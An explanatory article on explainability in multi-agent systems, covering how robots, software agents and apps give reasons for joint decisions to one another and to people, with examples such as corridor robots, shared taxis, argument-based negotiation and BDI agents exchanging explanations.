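# Explainability in multi-agent systems: how agents explain joint decisions to one another and to people

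## Agents, joint decisions and explanations: the basic ideas

Explainability in multi-agent systems is the study of how agents that act together give reasons for what they do, to one another and to the people their actions affect. An agent here is a person, robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey, lists satellites, language models and even a single finger of a robotic hand as agents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. Under the definition in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, two copies of one program form a multi-agent system if they read and write the same files, because each can then change what the other does or knows.

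Multi-agent systems are hard to explain because each agent's choice depends on the choices of the others, so the whole system can behave in ways that no single agent's design fully predicts. A person who understands every agent separately may still not understand what happened.

### Two robots and a corridor

In a hypothetical hospital, one corridor is too narrow for two delivery robots to pass each other. Robot A is carrying blood samples to the laboratory, and Robot B is carrying clean linen to a ward. A human dispatcher watches both on a screen and can overrule either. The robots reach opposite ends of the corridor at the same time, exchange a few messages and agree that A will go first. B pulls aside. Halfway along, A stops for two minutes to recalibrate a sensor, and the linen arrives late.

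A joint decision, such as who goes first, is a choice that binds several agents, whether they make it themselves or a scheduler or a person makes it for them. The dispatcher might later ask any of four questions about the decision, and each needs different evidence.

"Why did B yield?" concerns one agent's action, and the answer depends on what B knew and what it was trying to do. "Why this order?" concerns the joint decision. B's reasons are only part of the answer, because A and whoever wrote the priority rules also influenced the order. A nurse waiting for linen mostly wants to know whether the order was sensible. "Who caused the delay?" concerns how to divide responsibility, which might be shared between A, for stopping, and the dispatcher, for sending both robots out in the same minute.

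The last question is "Why does the whole fleet behave this way?" Suppose linen is late every morning. Perhaps every linen robot yields for good reason every time, and mornings happen to be full of blood samples. No single trip explains the pattern, and nobody need have intended it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the standard review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, gives the parallel of a rising crime rate, where people commit each crime on purpose but none of them means to raise the rate. Members of a committee, by contrast, form a joint intention, which can explain what the committee does. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same distinction. They would explain a jointly acting group by its intentions, and a mere collection of individuals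 by the causal history of their behaviour.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the fleet question separately. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) showed 20 people two kinds of summary of how simulated robot teams worked. One listed each robot's usual sequence of tasks, side by side. The other was a plan of the whole team's work, marking which robots shared a task and which tasks had to come first. People answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team plan, against 3.1 with the side-by-side summary. A likely reason is that each robot's most common sequence may not fit the most common sequences of the others, so readers piece together a joint behaviour that seldom occurs. The study was small and its participants were young. The team plan also did not show why particular robots had failed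 to do a particular task, and the researchers had to build a separate method for such questions.

### Explainer, explainee, explanandum

The explainer gives an explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is what needs explaining. When B tells the dispatcher why it pulled aside, B is the explainer, the dispatcher is the explainee, and B's pulling aside is the explanandum.

Miller reserves the role of explainee for a person. This is too narrow for a multi-agent system, where B may also need to explain its reasons to A, so Woodgate and colleagues allow programs in either role. The explainer also doesn't have to be the agent whose behaviour is being explained. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a household app that reports that the coffee machine refused an order because it was still cleaning itself. Fleet software could explain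 B's behaviour in the same way. An explanation may come before, during or after the event, and this timing matters between robots. Hearing "I am about to let you pass" helps A to plan, but the same reason given an hour later is useful only for the dispatcher's log.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers on AI often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that interpretability and explainability are often used interchangeably, and Miller equates the two. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish all three, which is useful when there are several kinds of observer.

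For them, B's behaviour is transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can access the relevant information about it. Information makes an object interpretable to an observer to the extent that it reduces the observer's uncertainty about the object or improves the observer's predictions. Explainability concerns whether reasons are available, and an explanation is a communication that conveys those reasons and is intended to make something understandable.

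If robot B publishes its full decision log, it is transparent to everyone in the building. Robot A may be able to read the log in a fraction of a second and then predict B's behavior better. The dispatcher can't make sense of ten thousand lines of numbers, so B is transparent to the dispatcher but not interpretable. A sentence from B about why it pulled aside might help the dispatcher understand that decision.

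Woodgate and colleagues also propose a test of usefulness. An explanation *E* of a subject *Y* is useful if it is truthful and if the explainee can make better inferences about *Y* from *E* and everything it has already observed, *o*, than from *o* alone. For example, if A has met B ten times in the corridor, and B yielded five times with no pattern that A could see, A's best forecast for the next meeting is even odds. B then explains that it yields whenever its battery is more than half full, and that the battery is full now. If that is true, A can forecast the next meeting with near certainty.

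The test needs both requirements, that an explanation be true and that it improve the recipient's forecasts. The ten thousand lines of log are true but don't improve the dispatcher's forecasts. The opposite failure, a false explanation that improves forecasts, is harder to spot. Suppose B in fact yields in the mornings, whatever its battery level, and happens to charge overnight. The battery explanation is then false, but it improves A's forecasts until the first day B charges at noon.

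Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be true or effective to count as one. Leue and colleagues would make provable correctness part of the definition. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, counts material as an explanation only if it has explanatory value for the particular person. For Woodgate and colleagues, the intention to make something understandable is enough, and truth and effect determine only whether the explanation is useful. Their definition seems the most practical where agents have interests of their own, because it allows an explanation to be false or to fail.

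### Explaining and justifying

A causal explanation identifies what produced a decision, while a justification gives reasons to accept it. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) say that a justification need not have any connection to how the system reached the decision. They use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an account matches the logic the system actually used.

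Suppose the hospital's scheduling software settled the corridor dispute by serial number, lower number first, and A had the lower number. "Samples are urgent and linen can wait" would be an excellent justification for letting A go first, but a false explanation of why it did. The mistake does no harm that day, but if a linen robot with a low number later meets a sample carrier with a higher one, the linen will go first, and anyone who took the justification for an explanation will have wrongly expected the samples to.

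An explanation can also be a justification. The hospital may have a norm, a shared standard of expected behaviour, that samples go before linen. If B yielded because its program applies that norm, the norm both explains and justifies the yielding. Woodgate and colleagues report that some philosophers go further and hold that promise-keeping and rule-following have no proper causal explanation, only a normative one in terms of commitments and prohibitions.

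The distinction is nearly as old as explanation by computers. Early expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, explained a conclusion by printing the rules they had applied. Users found this inadequate, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, so developers began to supply arguments for the conclusion as well, and researchers argued that these made people more willing to adopt the systems. The review also warns that reliance on justification can become persuasion. Miller notes that when the goal is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve the explainer better, even though that person only wanted to understand.

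Lawyers draw the line between explanation and justification differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) defines an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision. A justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision is right and just. By that standard, the sentence about urgent samples would not count as a justification of what the scheduler did, because it leaves out the serial numbers. The looser sense common in computing at least makes it easy to describe the danger that a justification can be sound but unfaithful.

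### Why this rather than that

People seldom want every cause of an event. Miller concludes from the research that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The event that happened is called the fact, and the alternative that did not happen is called the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between them.

The right answer to a why-question depends on the foil. If someone asks why B yielded rather than driving on, the answer is that A was carrying samples. If they ask why B yielded rather than taking the lift, the answer is that the lift was out of order, and A's samples are irrelevant. The foil can also be another agent or another time, as in a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that Miller reports. Someone might ask why B yielded when Robot C, in the same position, did not, or why B yielded today but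 not yesterday. Comparisons between agents come naturally when there are many of them.

Contrastive answers, which explain why an agent did one thing instead of another, are shorter than full explanations of what it did. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes a software agent that fetches coffee. When asked why it picked up its own staff card, the agent gives six reasons, including that it wanted coffee from the kitchen, that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two reasons, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated agent programs, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer exceeded about ten items.

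A counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different, for example that B would have driven on if A had been carrying linen too. It is easily confused with a contrastive question, which asks why some other outcome did not happen. Counterfactuals matter for working out who caused the delay because, on one long-standing view of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test can identify more than one cause. The linen would have been on time if A had not stopped, but also if the dispatcher had staggered the departures, so some further criterion is needed to choose between these causes or divide the blame.

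### Generation, communication, reception

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), a review of systems that almost all explained themselves to people, adopts a three-phase model of explanation. In generation, the explainer works out the reasons. In communication, it chooses what to pass on and in what form, such as a sentence, a picture or a coloured light on the robot's body. In reception, the explainee interprets the explanation. An explanation can go wrong in any phase. B may misidentify its own reasons, or identify them correctly but send the dispatcher all ten thousand lines, or send one clear sentence that the dispatcher misreads.

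How hard it is to generate an explanation depends on how the agent works. A BDI agent is a program built around explicit beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent updates its beliefs from what it senses, works out which goals are open to it, keeps the achievable ones and carries out a plan for them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations, by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards.

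If B is a BDI agent, its memory contains "A is carrying samples" and "let samples pass", and it generates an explanation largely by finding the items that influenced its choice. If B learned to yield by reinforcement, its policy is often a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for samples or politeness, so someone has to reconstruct the reasons from outside. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on ways to do this or to train policies that are readable from the start. The distinction between the two kinds of agent is less sharp than it used to be, because developers now build machine learning, including language models, into BDI agents. When a neural network produces one of these agents' beliefs, people can read the belief but not how the network arrived at it.

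Even a well-meant explanation can fail at the reception phase. Winikoff tested his explanations on 104 people, who judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones. Their median ratings out of 5 were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. A third group, which read no explanation, gave median ratings of 3.33 and 3.5. Neither kind of explanation did reliably better than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios people who had read the full version were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who had read nothing. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put readers off.

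Trust is an awkward measure of how good an explanation is, since an honest account of a bad decision ought to lower it. When robot B explains a decision to robot A, a more direct measure is whether A then gets better at its own task, as Woodgate and colleagues suggest. In the corridor example, that would mean fewer stand-offs and shorter waits.

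## Why agents that must agree need one another's reasons

The robots in the corridor could settle their dispute without giving reasons, either by following a fixed rule such as "samples first" or by choosing at random. Reasons take effort to produce and can reveal private information, so they are worth giving only if they achieve something that a rule, an order or an offer without reasons can't.

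### Judging a decision when its goal is unknown

Most research on explainable AI deals with programs whose goal everyone knows. A program that reads X-rays, for example, should get the diagnosis right, and a doctor who doubts an answer wants to know how the program reached it. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that decisions balancing several people's wishes are harder to judge, because the people affected don't know the system's goal. That goal depends on what the others want, and each person knows only their own wishes. Simple, readable software doesn't solve this. A survey by Suryanarayana et al. also finds that explanations are needed even when programs aren't opaque, wherever a system combines private preferences, such as budgets or free hours, into one decision.

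In Kraus and colleagues' main example, an app proposes that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride will take 30 minutes and cost Bob $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first, which may upset him. The app could explain the proposal in several ways, each of which reveals something different about Alice.

| What the app tells Bob | How it helps him judge | What it reveals about Alice |
|---|---|---|
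| Sharing saves you $10 | Gives a reason to share, but none for the order | Nothing |
| Her stop is on your way and adds only 5 minutes | Shows that the order costs him little | Roughly where she is going |
| Dropping you first would add 15 minutes to her trip | Lets him compare her loss with his | What a detour would cost her |
| She is paying $30 | Suggests that the higher fare may count | Her fare |
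| She teaches at 8 am and would be late | Shows that she has a deadline | Her job and part of her timetable |

These facts fit at least three rules. The app may be keeping the total delay down, favouring whoever pays more, or protecting people with deadlines. All three put Alice first today, so Bob can't tell from the decision which one the app follows. This matters to him because the rules would treat him differently on a day when he pays more or has the early class. The fact most likely to persuade him, Alice's 8 o'clock class, is probably also the one she would least like a stranger to know.

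The second example is a school timetable. Alice and Bob must each teach for four hours, and they can't teach at the same time. Bob prefers to teach between 10 am and 3 pm, but he could start as early as 9 or finish as late as 4. Alice prefers 10 am to 2 pm. She could start as early as 8, but she can't teach after 2. The program gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4.

A program has scheduled two teachers, Alice and Bob, and Bob has to stay until 4. He can't tell whether this was unavoidable or the program scheduled him this way to suit Alice. It was unavoidable, because the teachers' limits leave exactly eight usable hours, from 8 to 4, for eight hours of teaching, and only Bob can cover the last two. Telling him so would show that no timetable could have spared him, but it would also reveal that Alice isn't free after 2 that day. Alice has a similar complaint about starting at 8, and answering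 it would reveal that Bob can't come in before 9. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the program should disclose such things if the two are friends, or if they are new to the school and have never met. They also suggest a chart of everyone's hours, which would be the clearest answer but would reveal the most.

Later experiments tested whether such reasons matter to people. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, showed 207 computer science students group decisions designed to treat them badly. In one, a program divided the space in a shared storage depot. If Alice asks why her bed was left out, their software solves the problem again with her bed included and compares the two solutions. Suppose her bed would displace Bob's. Bob values his at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the group would lose 2.

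One group of students read the full comparison, another read only the total loss, and a third read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". In the depot case, average satisfaction with the decision started at 1.52 out of 5. It was 1.58 after the apology, 2.20 after the total loss and 2.77 after the full comparison. The wish to complain started at 4.32 and fell to 4.11, 3.79 and 2.97, in the same order. Real reasons therefore raised satisfaction and reduced the wish to complain more than the apology did, though most students remained dissatisfied, as one would expect when the decision hadn't changed.

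However, people can become more satisfied with a joint decision without understanding it any better, so satisfaction is a poor measure of their ability to judge it. In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) trained a program to choose which facts to tell passengers after a shared taxi ride. For one ride costing $7.53, it showed that a private taxi would have cost 83% more and left out the $2.50 bus fare. In a test with 156 people, those who saw the chosen facts were more satisfied than those who saw the cost and duration of both alternatives. Zar and colleagues acknowledge that none of these facts explains why the system put those passengers in that taxi.

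Kraus raised a related puzzle in a 2023 talk, also called *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*. Telling a wedding guest that a different seating plan would reduce the total friendship at the tables does not change where the guest sits. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them takes nothing from the sender and does not change the outcome. Kraus tentatively suggests that explanations change what people believe others consider fair, and how much they themselves care about fairness. If that is right, explanations work partly because people learn from them what the goal was, the information that Kraus and colleagues said was missing.

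### Finding agreements that bare offers miss

When no central program decides, the agents have to bargain. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998) designed software agents that attach reasons to their proposals and refusals, an approach now known as argumentation-based negotiation. In their example, two home-improvement agents want to hang things. Agent *a* wants to hang a picture and has the picture, a screw, a hammer and a screwdriver, but no nail. Agent *b* wants to hang a mirror and has the mirror and a nail. Agent *b* only knows how to hang a mirror with a nail and a hammer, but *a* knows that a screw and a screwdriver also work.

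First, *a* asks for the nail and explains that it needs it for the picture. Agent *b* refuses, because it needs the nail for its mirror. If the agents could only exchange offers, the talks would probably end there, because *b* knows of no use for the screw and screwdriver that *a* could offer in return. Instead, *a* argues that a mirror can hang from a screw, and adds that it needs neither the screw nor the screwdriver itself. Agent *b* had insisted on the nail because it knew no other way to hang its mirror. It adds the new method to its beliefs, gives up the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents can hang what they wanted. Neither could have done so before the exchange, because *a* had no nail and *b* had no hammer.

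The deal depends on two generous assumptions by Parsons and colleagues, that each agent believes whatever the other tells it and that each gives away on request anything it doesn't plan to use. A less trusting *b* might require proof that a screw will hold a mirror. The conflict was also only about means. If both agents had wanted to hang pictures and had only one nail and no other method, no argument could have satisfied both. Parsons and colleagues suggested that giving reasons makes agreement more likely and faster, but they offered the example as an illustration and ran no experiment.

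Recent studies with people give some support to the idea that parties who must agree need one another's reasons. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers, and found that the AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often. When the two sides had a lot of room for joint gain, sellers did better with an AI mediator than with a human, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. To suggest a good trade-off, a mediator has to know what each side cares about, and offers alone reveal that slowly. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) used language-model components to build a mediator that prepares people before they negotiate. Its error in inferring people's preferences was 36% lower than that of professional mediators, and people reported trusting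 it about as much. The experiments measured how prepared people felt but did not show whether they reached better deals.

Reasons don't always make people more willing to agree. In an experiment Kraus described in a 2023 talk, 57 people considered an automated mediator's proposals for where to put a bus stop or how to divide an inheritance. They accepted more often and made fewer counteroffers when the mediator gave explanations. But *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining with AI help, found that people who consulted an AI adviser accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, against 49.8% for people who could have consulted it but didn't. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's strategic reasoning made people stricter. However, the players chose whether to use the adviser, so those who did may have been pickier from the start.

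These results are compatible because the mediator was arguing for its own proposal, while the adviser was helping one side look after its interests. Like trust, the acceptance rate is an awkward measure, since an honest reason can rightly lower it. A better measure is whether the parties find deals that leave both better off, as *a* and *b* did.

### Predicting what others will do

Agents that never negotiate still have to anticipate one another. Woodgate and colleagues describe an agent as working from a model of the other agents, which may include their beliefs, goals and abilities. When agent B's behaviour doesn't match agent A's model of it, A's plans start to fail, and an explanation from B is one way to correct the model.

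A needs only B's announcement "I will pull aside" for a single meeting in the corridor. A reason, such as B's battery rule, also applies to later meetings, including those with robots B has never met.

Kraus's talk included a test of this with 88 people. They saw the plan of a team of simulated rescue robots, an alternative plan, and an explanation of whether the team could carry out the alternative, such as that the robots cannot rescue the victim because Robot I needs help from Robot III. People then predicted whether new plans were feasible. They got 3.1 out of 4 right on average, against 0.6 with explanations from an older method. If the questions were yes or no, guessing would have scored about 2, so the older explanations probably misled people, and the advantage over no explanation would be smaller.

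Woodgate and colleagues note that agents and people who work together for a long time come to predict each other better and may need fewer explanations. They need more again when newcomers join or circumstances change.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

When an agent refuses a proposal without giving a reason, the other agent doesn't know what was wrong with it. In the scheme of Parsons and colleagues, *b* can object to *a*'s request itself or to one of the steps that led to it, including a false assumption about what *b* believes or wants. Suppose *b* had already used its nail. If *b* just said "no", *a* might keep improving its offer for something *b* no longer has. If *b* said "I have no nail", *a* would stop negotiating at once and look elsewhere.

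Either side can correct the other. Kraus and colleagues imagine that Bob believes there are plenty of taxis at 8 am, when there are very few, and the app can correct him by telling him so. But the app might be wrong. If Bob knows that roadworks have closed the street to Alice's stop, he can challenge the app's estimate that the detour adds only 5 minutes, provided the app has given him that estimate. Woodgate and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which people who receive explanations can contest decisions and the explainer can improve.

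This argument is easy to accept but has less experimental support than the others. In the study by Zehtabi and colleagues, every real explanation defended the original decision, so the results can't show whether the students would have noticed a bad one. An explanation that makes people less inclined to complain could even stop them from reporting an error.

### Could agents share their data instead?

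Instead of giving reasons, agents could share their data with one another. If one agent can read another's memory, it might work out the other's reasons for itself.

Two robots that run the same program will reach the same conclusion from the same data, so one can recalculate the other's choice without an explanation. This doesn't work when agents reason differently. Parsons and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to reconstruct another's argument from the argument's starting facts, because the two may use different rules of inference. Their agents therefore send the complete chain of reasoning, including the rules they applied at each step.

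If agent *a* had sent *b* everything it believed, even a compatible *b* would have had to search for the fact about screws. Agent *a*'s argument picked out the one fact that mattered to *b*'s mirror. People need this help even more, as the dispatcher did with B's ten thousand lines of log. Kraus and colleagues observe that as the number of agents grows, a larger share of a decision's causes is irrelevant to any one person. Sharing all the data would also reveal all of Alice's preferences to Bob, while a short explanation might need only one.

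### When more information does harm

A more troubling objection is that information can leave everyone worse off. In an example from Woodgate and colleagues, drivers who all learn about an extra road can all end up with longer delays.

In an invented example, twenty drivers cross a town by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 25 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Then they all learn of a lane that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time to drive. Using both narrow roads looks quicker than using a wide one, so everybody does it. Each narrow road now carries 20 cars, and the trip takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. No driver can gain by going back to a wide road, because it takes 25 minutes and a narrow one takes 20. If only four drivers had known about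 the lane, their trips would have taken 24 minutes and the other sixteen drivers' trips 37. The average would have been lower than with the even split, but most drivers would have taken two minutes longer.

The study that Woodgate and colleagues cite for the traffic case supports full information more than their summary suggests. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose a departure time and one of two roads, and each road's capacity varies by chance. They aimed to challenge the assumption that driver information always reduces congestion. But in their model, perfectly informing all drivers does lower expected travel costs, so the warning concerns information that falls short of that. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, later built a model closer to the lane example, in which some drivers know about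 more roads than others do. People may also adapt. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information led to worse results at first, but to better results in the long run than giving no information.

The harm in the lane example arises because each driver acts on the information independently. If the twenty drivers could make a binding agreement to leave the lane empty, each would save five minutes, and the arithmetic above would be their reason to agree. The example therefore supports caution when agents remain free to act as they please, but much less so when they are making a binding joint decision.

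An agent can also hurt itself by sharing information. A buyer who explains that their old machine broke this morning gives the seller a reason to hold out for a higher price. Woodgate and colleagues cite evidence that negotiators who withhold information can do better for themselves, partly through deception. Parsons and colleagues accept that an agent needn't reveal its reasons when doing so would harm its interests.

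In theory, an agent can hide little by staying silent. Zar and colleagues analysed a taxi app whose goal is to make its passenger think a private taxi is expensive. The app has the true price and may withhold it but may not lie. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from $10 to $20. If the app stays silent, the passenger guesses $15, so the app does better to reveal any higher price. Silence then suggests a price below $15, the passenger guesses $12.50, and the app does better to reveal $13 or $14 as well. Repeating this reasoning leads the passenger to treat silence as meaning $10, so the app does best to reveal any price above the minimum.

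That result holds only if the passenger knows what information the app has and draws every inference. In the ride experiments, real passengers were happier with selected facts, so withholding information can still help when the other side is human. It can also help between programs when one can't be sure what information the other has.

### The cost in time

Reasons take time to work out, send and check. For the agents of Parsons and colleagues, the time needed depends on the logic they use. In full first-order logic, which can make general statements about all objects of a kind, a search for an argument may never end if no argument exists. In propositional logic, which deals only with fixed statements, the search always ends but can take impractically long. If the agents use only simple rules of the form "if these things hold, then so does that", the time grows only in proportion to the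 number of statements.

The delay was tolerable for the group decisions that Zehtabi and colleagues studied. Explaining a decision usually took less time than making it for wedding seating and vehicle routes, but more for the storage depot and for sharing out tasks. The two times usually differed by no more than a factor of ten, and the difference didn't grow as the problems got larger.

A tenfold difference in time matters little when agents are planning a school timetable, but it matters a great deal when two drones are about to collide. Woodgate and colleagues recommend simple explanations for quick decisions and fuller ones when there is time. In an emergency, agents can follow a fixed rule and give their reasons afterwards. Those reasons come too late to change that decision, but they can still reveal a fault in the rule before the next one.

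### When the need is real

Reasons are worth giving when agents have different information or goals and the recipient can act on what it learns. Two identical robots that share all their data don't need to exchange reasons, and neither do two robots that follow a right-of-way rule they both know. If another company's robot enters the corridor with its own program and deliveries, each side has to learn what the other is trying to do, and a reason may reveal a route that suits both. A nurse who can't see the robots' priorities needs reasons even more, especially if she can challenge the order or change the next day's schedule.

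Agents need one another's reasons least when one agent's gain is another's loss. An honest reason then mostly helps the opponent, who has little cause to believe it. Most joint decisions mix shared and conflicting interests. Bob and Alice both gain from sharing the taxi and disagree only about who gets out first, so each has an interest in giving enough reasons to keep the arrangement going while withholding others.

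## How one software agent explains itself to another

In *Not just for humans*, Omicini (2020) argues that agents should explain themselves first to other agents, although software that explains its decisions usually does so to people. He imagines a legal support system in which one agent has learned from databases of past cases and another reasons by logic from a body of law. A shared message format would let the two agents exchange suggestions, but they would also have to understand each other's suggestions to build a joint proposal for the people who decide. Omicini therefore wants every agent, however it works inside, to have a module that turns its reasoning into symbols that other agents can process.

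One of Omicini's arguments concerns open systems, which agents of many different designs can join and leave. Agents in such a system cannot assume that the others say only what they believe, and reputations are of little use when the membership keeps changing. Omicini concludes that agents should share how they reached their conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. This helps less than he suggests, because a dishonest agent can invent reasons as easily as conclusions, although a longer explanation gives the receiver more to check. His argument from differences in design is stronger, since two honest agents can still fail to understand each other if one uses rules and the other uses numerical weights. Omicini built no system to test his thesis. The researchers who took it up have mostly started with BDI agents, whose reasoning is already symbolic.

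### One explanation from start to finish

Beaumont, Yan and Collier (2025), in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, describe an explanation between two driverless cars. Car A detects a pedestrian on a crosswalk and brakes. Car B hasn't detected the pedestrian, so it doesn't understand why A is braking. Both are BDI agents, but A is written in the programming language Jason and B in ASTRA. The researchers had designed the exchange but not yet run it.

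Vehicle B can brake without knowing why vehicle A is stopping, but it needs the reason to decide what to do next. B can drive round A if A is letting out a passenger, but doing so could kill someone if A is stopping for a pedestrian.

As A drives, its software logs each step of its reasoning. The table lists the entries in order, with what remains of each in the explanation A later sends.

| A's log | In the explanation |
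|---|---|
| Perceived a pedestrian at the crosswalk | Left out |
| Added the belief that a pedestrian is at the crosswalk | Belief: pedestrian at crosswalk |
| Created the goal of slowing down | Goal: slow down |
| Selected the plan for slowing down | Left out |
| Created an intention to slow down | Intention: slow down |
| Started to brake | The action that B asked about |

B begins by sending A a request in which it names the action, braking, in a vocabulary for vehicle behaviour that both cars know, and identifies itself as a BDI agent written in ASTRA. B doesn't know how A works, so it asks in the most general terms available. It could first ask what kind of agent A is, but Beaumont and colleagues note that this may be impractical on the road.

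A finds the braking in its log and follows the recorded causes backwards. It braked because it intended to slow down, the intention came from the goal of slowing down, and the goal came from the belief about the pedestrian. A can tell from the request that B is also a BDI agent, so it leaves out the details specific to Jason and keeps the concepts both languages share. A repeats B's question in its reply so that B can interpret the message without looking up earlier ones.

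B then compares A's belief with its own plans. Beaumont and colleagues hope it will find a plan for stopping when there is a pedestrian. Their design doesn't cover whether B should believe A. B could add the pedestrian to its own beliefs at once or wait for its camera to confirm the report. If nobody turns out to be there, B could trust A less in future.

Beaumont and colleagues list the difference between explanations and other messages among their open questions. A could arguably have announced "pedestrian at the crosswalk" without mentioning goals and intentions. Part of the difference is that an explanation answers a question. A may hold thousands of beliefs, and B's question about the braking lets A pick out the one B needs.

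### Choosing what to send

A real car's log would have far more than six entries, so A has to choose what to include. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) defines which beliefs, goals and preferences belong in an answer. Each item includes the time when it mattered, because an agent can do the same thing twice for different reasons. If A brakes for a red light and a minute later for a pedestrian, the log shows which reason applied each time, while A's program shows only that either could be a reason for braking.

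Under one rule, an agent explaining an action leaves out conditions that its own earlier steps brought about. Let *C* be the condition for the action and *S* the facts that earlier steps established. The agent reports only *C′*, where *S* and *C′* together imply *C*. Suppose a household robot can take a beer only if the fridge is open and there is beer inside. If the robot has just opened the fridge, *S* is "the fridge is open", so the robot mentions only its belief that there was beer inside.

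For contrastive questions, *AgentSpeaX* also removes reasons that would have supported the alternative equally well. If B asks why A braked rather than changed lanes, A mentions only the lorry in the next lane, because the pedestrian was a reason to do either. The answer is short and correct, but B still doesn't know about the pedestrian. Both rules select reasons by the logic of A's choice and ignore what B already knows. To fill the gaps in B's knowledge, A would need a model of what B knows, or B would have to ask follow-up questions.

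Winikoff and colleagues add two message types to KQML, an established language for messages between agents. An agent requests an explanation with AskWhy, and the other agent replies with TellWhy. Their working program computes explanations from the logs of Jason agents. It shows that the rules for computing explanations can be implemented, but not that an agent benefits from the explanations.

### What exists and what is missing

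In *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025) surveyed earlier work and found that research on explaining BDI agents had mostly targeted people. They divided explanation into five tasks and proposed how to adapt each one when the audience is another agent. Their simple prototype, written in ASTRA, handles three of the five.

| Task | Earlier systems | Proposal for agents | State of the work |
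|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting an explanation | On-screen interfaces, why-questions, dialogue | A protocol for requests and replies | Not in the prototype; *AgentSpeaX* defined two message types in 2026 |
| Collecting the material | Automatic logging | Automatic logging plus entries that programmers choose | In the prototype |
| Storing it | Trees or logs | Labels for beliefs, plans and actions, and for the links between them | In the prototype |
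| Building the explanation | Retrieving stored material and processing it | Retrieval and processing that developers can adjust | In the prototype |
| Communicating it | Text, dialogue, on-screen interfaces | A common format that programs can process | Proposed |

The prototype includes only the tasks that an agent can do alone. The two missing tasks require agreement between agents, and so between their developers. A protocol for explained recommendations already provides some of that agreement for a narrower purpose, letting the receiver accept, reject or ask for more detail.

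Beaumont and colleagues suggest that agents could use explanations to account for departures from norms, to justify the reputations they give one another and to learn together, but they report no results for these applications. Woodgate and colleagues recommend testing whether an agent that receives an explanation then does its own job better, but this has not been done yet either. The ontology proposal leaves evaluation for further analysis.

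### Translating between agents of different designs

Car A condenses its log using a method from a framework for explaining agents to people. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) explain the same events at different levels of detail. In their example, a household robot fetches beer for its owner but must keep to a limit of ten a day.

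Programmers get a list of twelve events to explain why the robot refused to bring another beer, including the number of the reasoning cycle and the functions that the robot called. Designers get a shorter account of the robot's goals and plans. The robot adopts the goal of bringing beer, finds no plan that applies and switches to a plan for refusing. The owner would get three events, and the one that explains the refusal is that the daily limit ruled out the request.

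Each level has its own set of events and a function that links every event to the events that explain it. Above the lowest level, a second function links each event to the more detailed events it stands for. Explanations at different levels must also be consistent. For example, if Car A's intention to slow down explains the braking in the short account, the log entries that the intention stands for must help explain the log entry for braking.

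Yan and colleagues' tool generates the accounts for programmers and designers from Jason agents' logs. The account for the owner remains a proposal, because someone would have to add knowledge about the robot's job that the logs don't contain.

Their example also shows how a literal translation could mislead. The programmers' account ends by listing the goal "owner has beer" as achieved, even though the robot has refused to bring the beer. This apparently means only that the robot has finished dealing with the request. A Jason programmer would probably know that, but an agent of another design might conclude that the owner has a beer.

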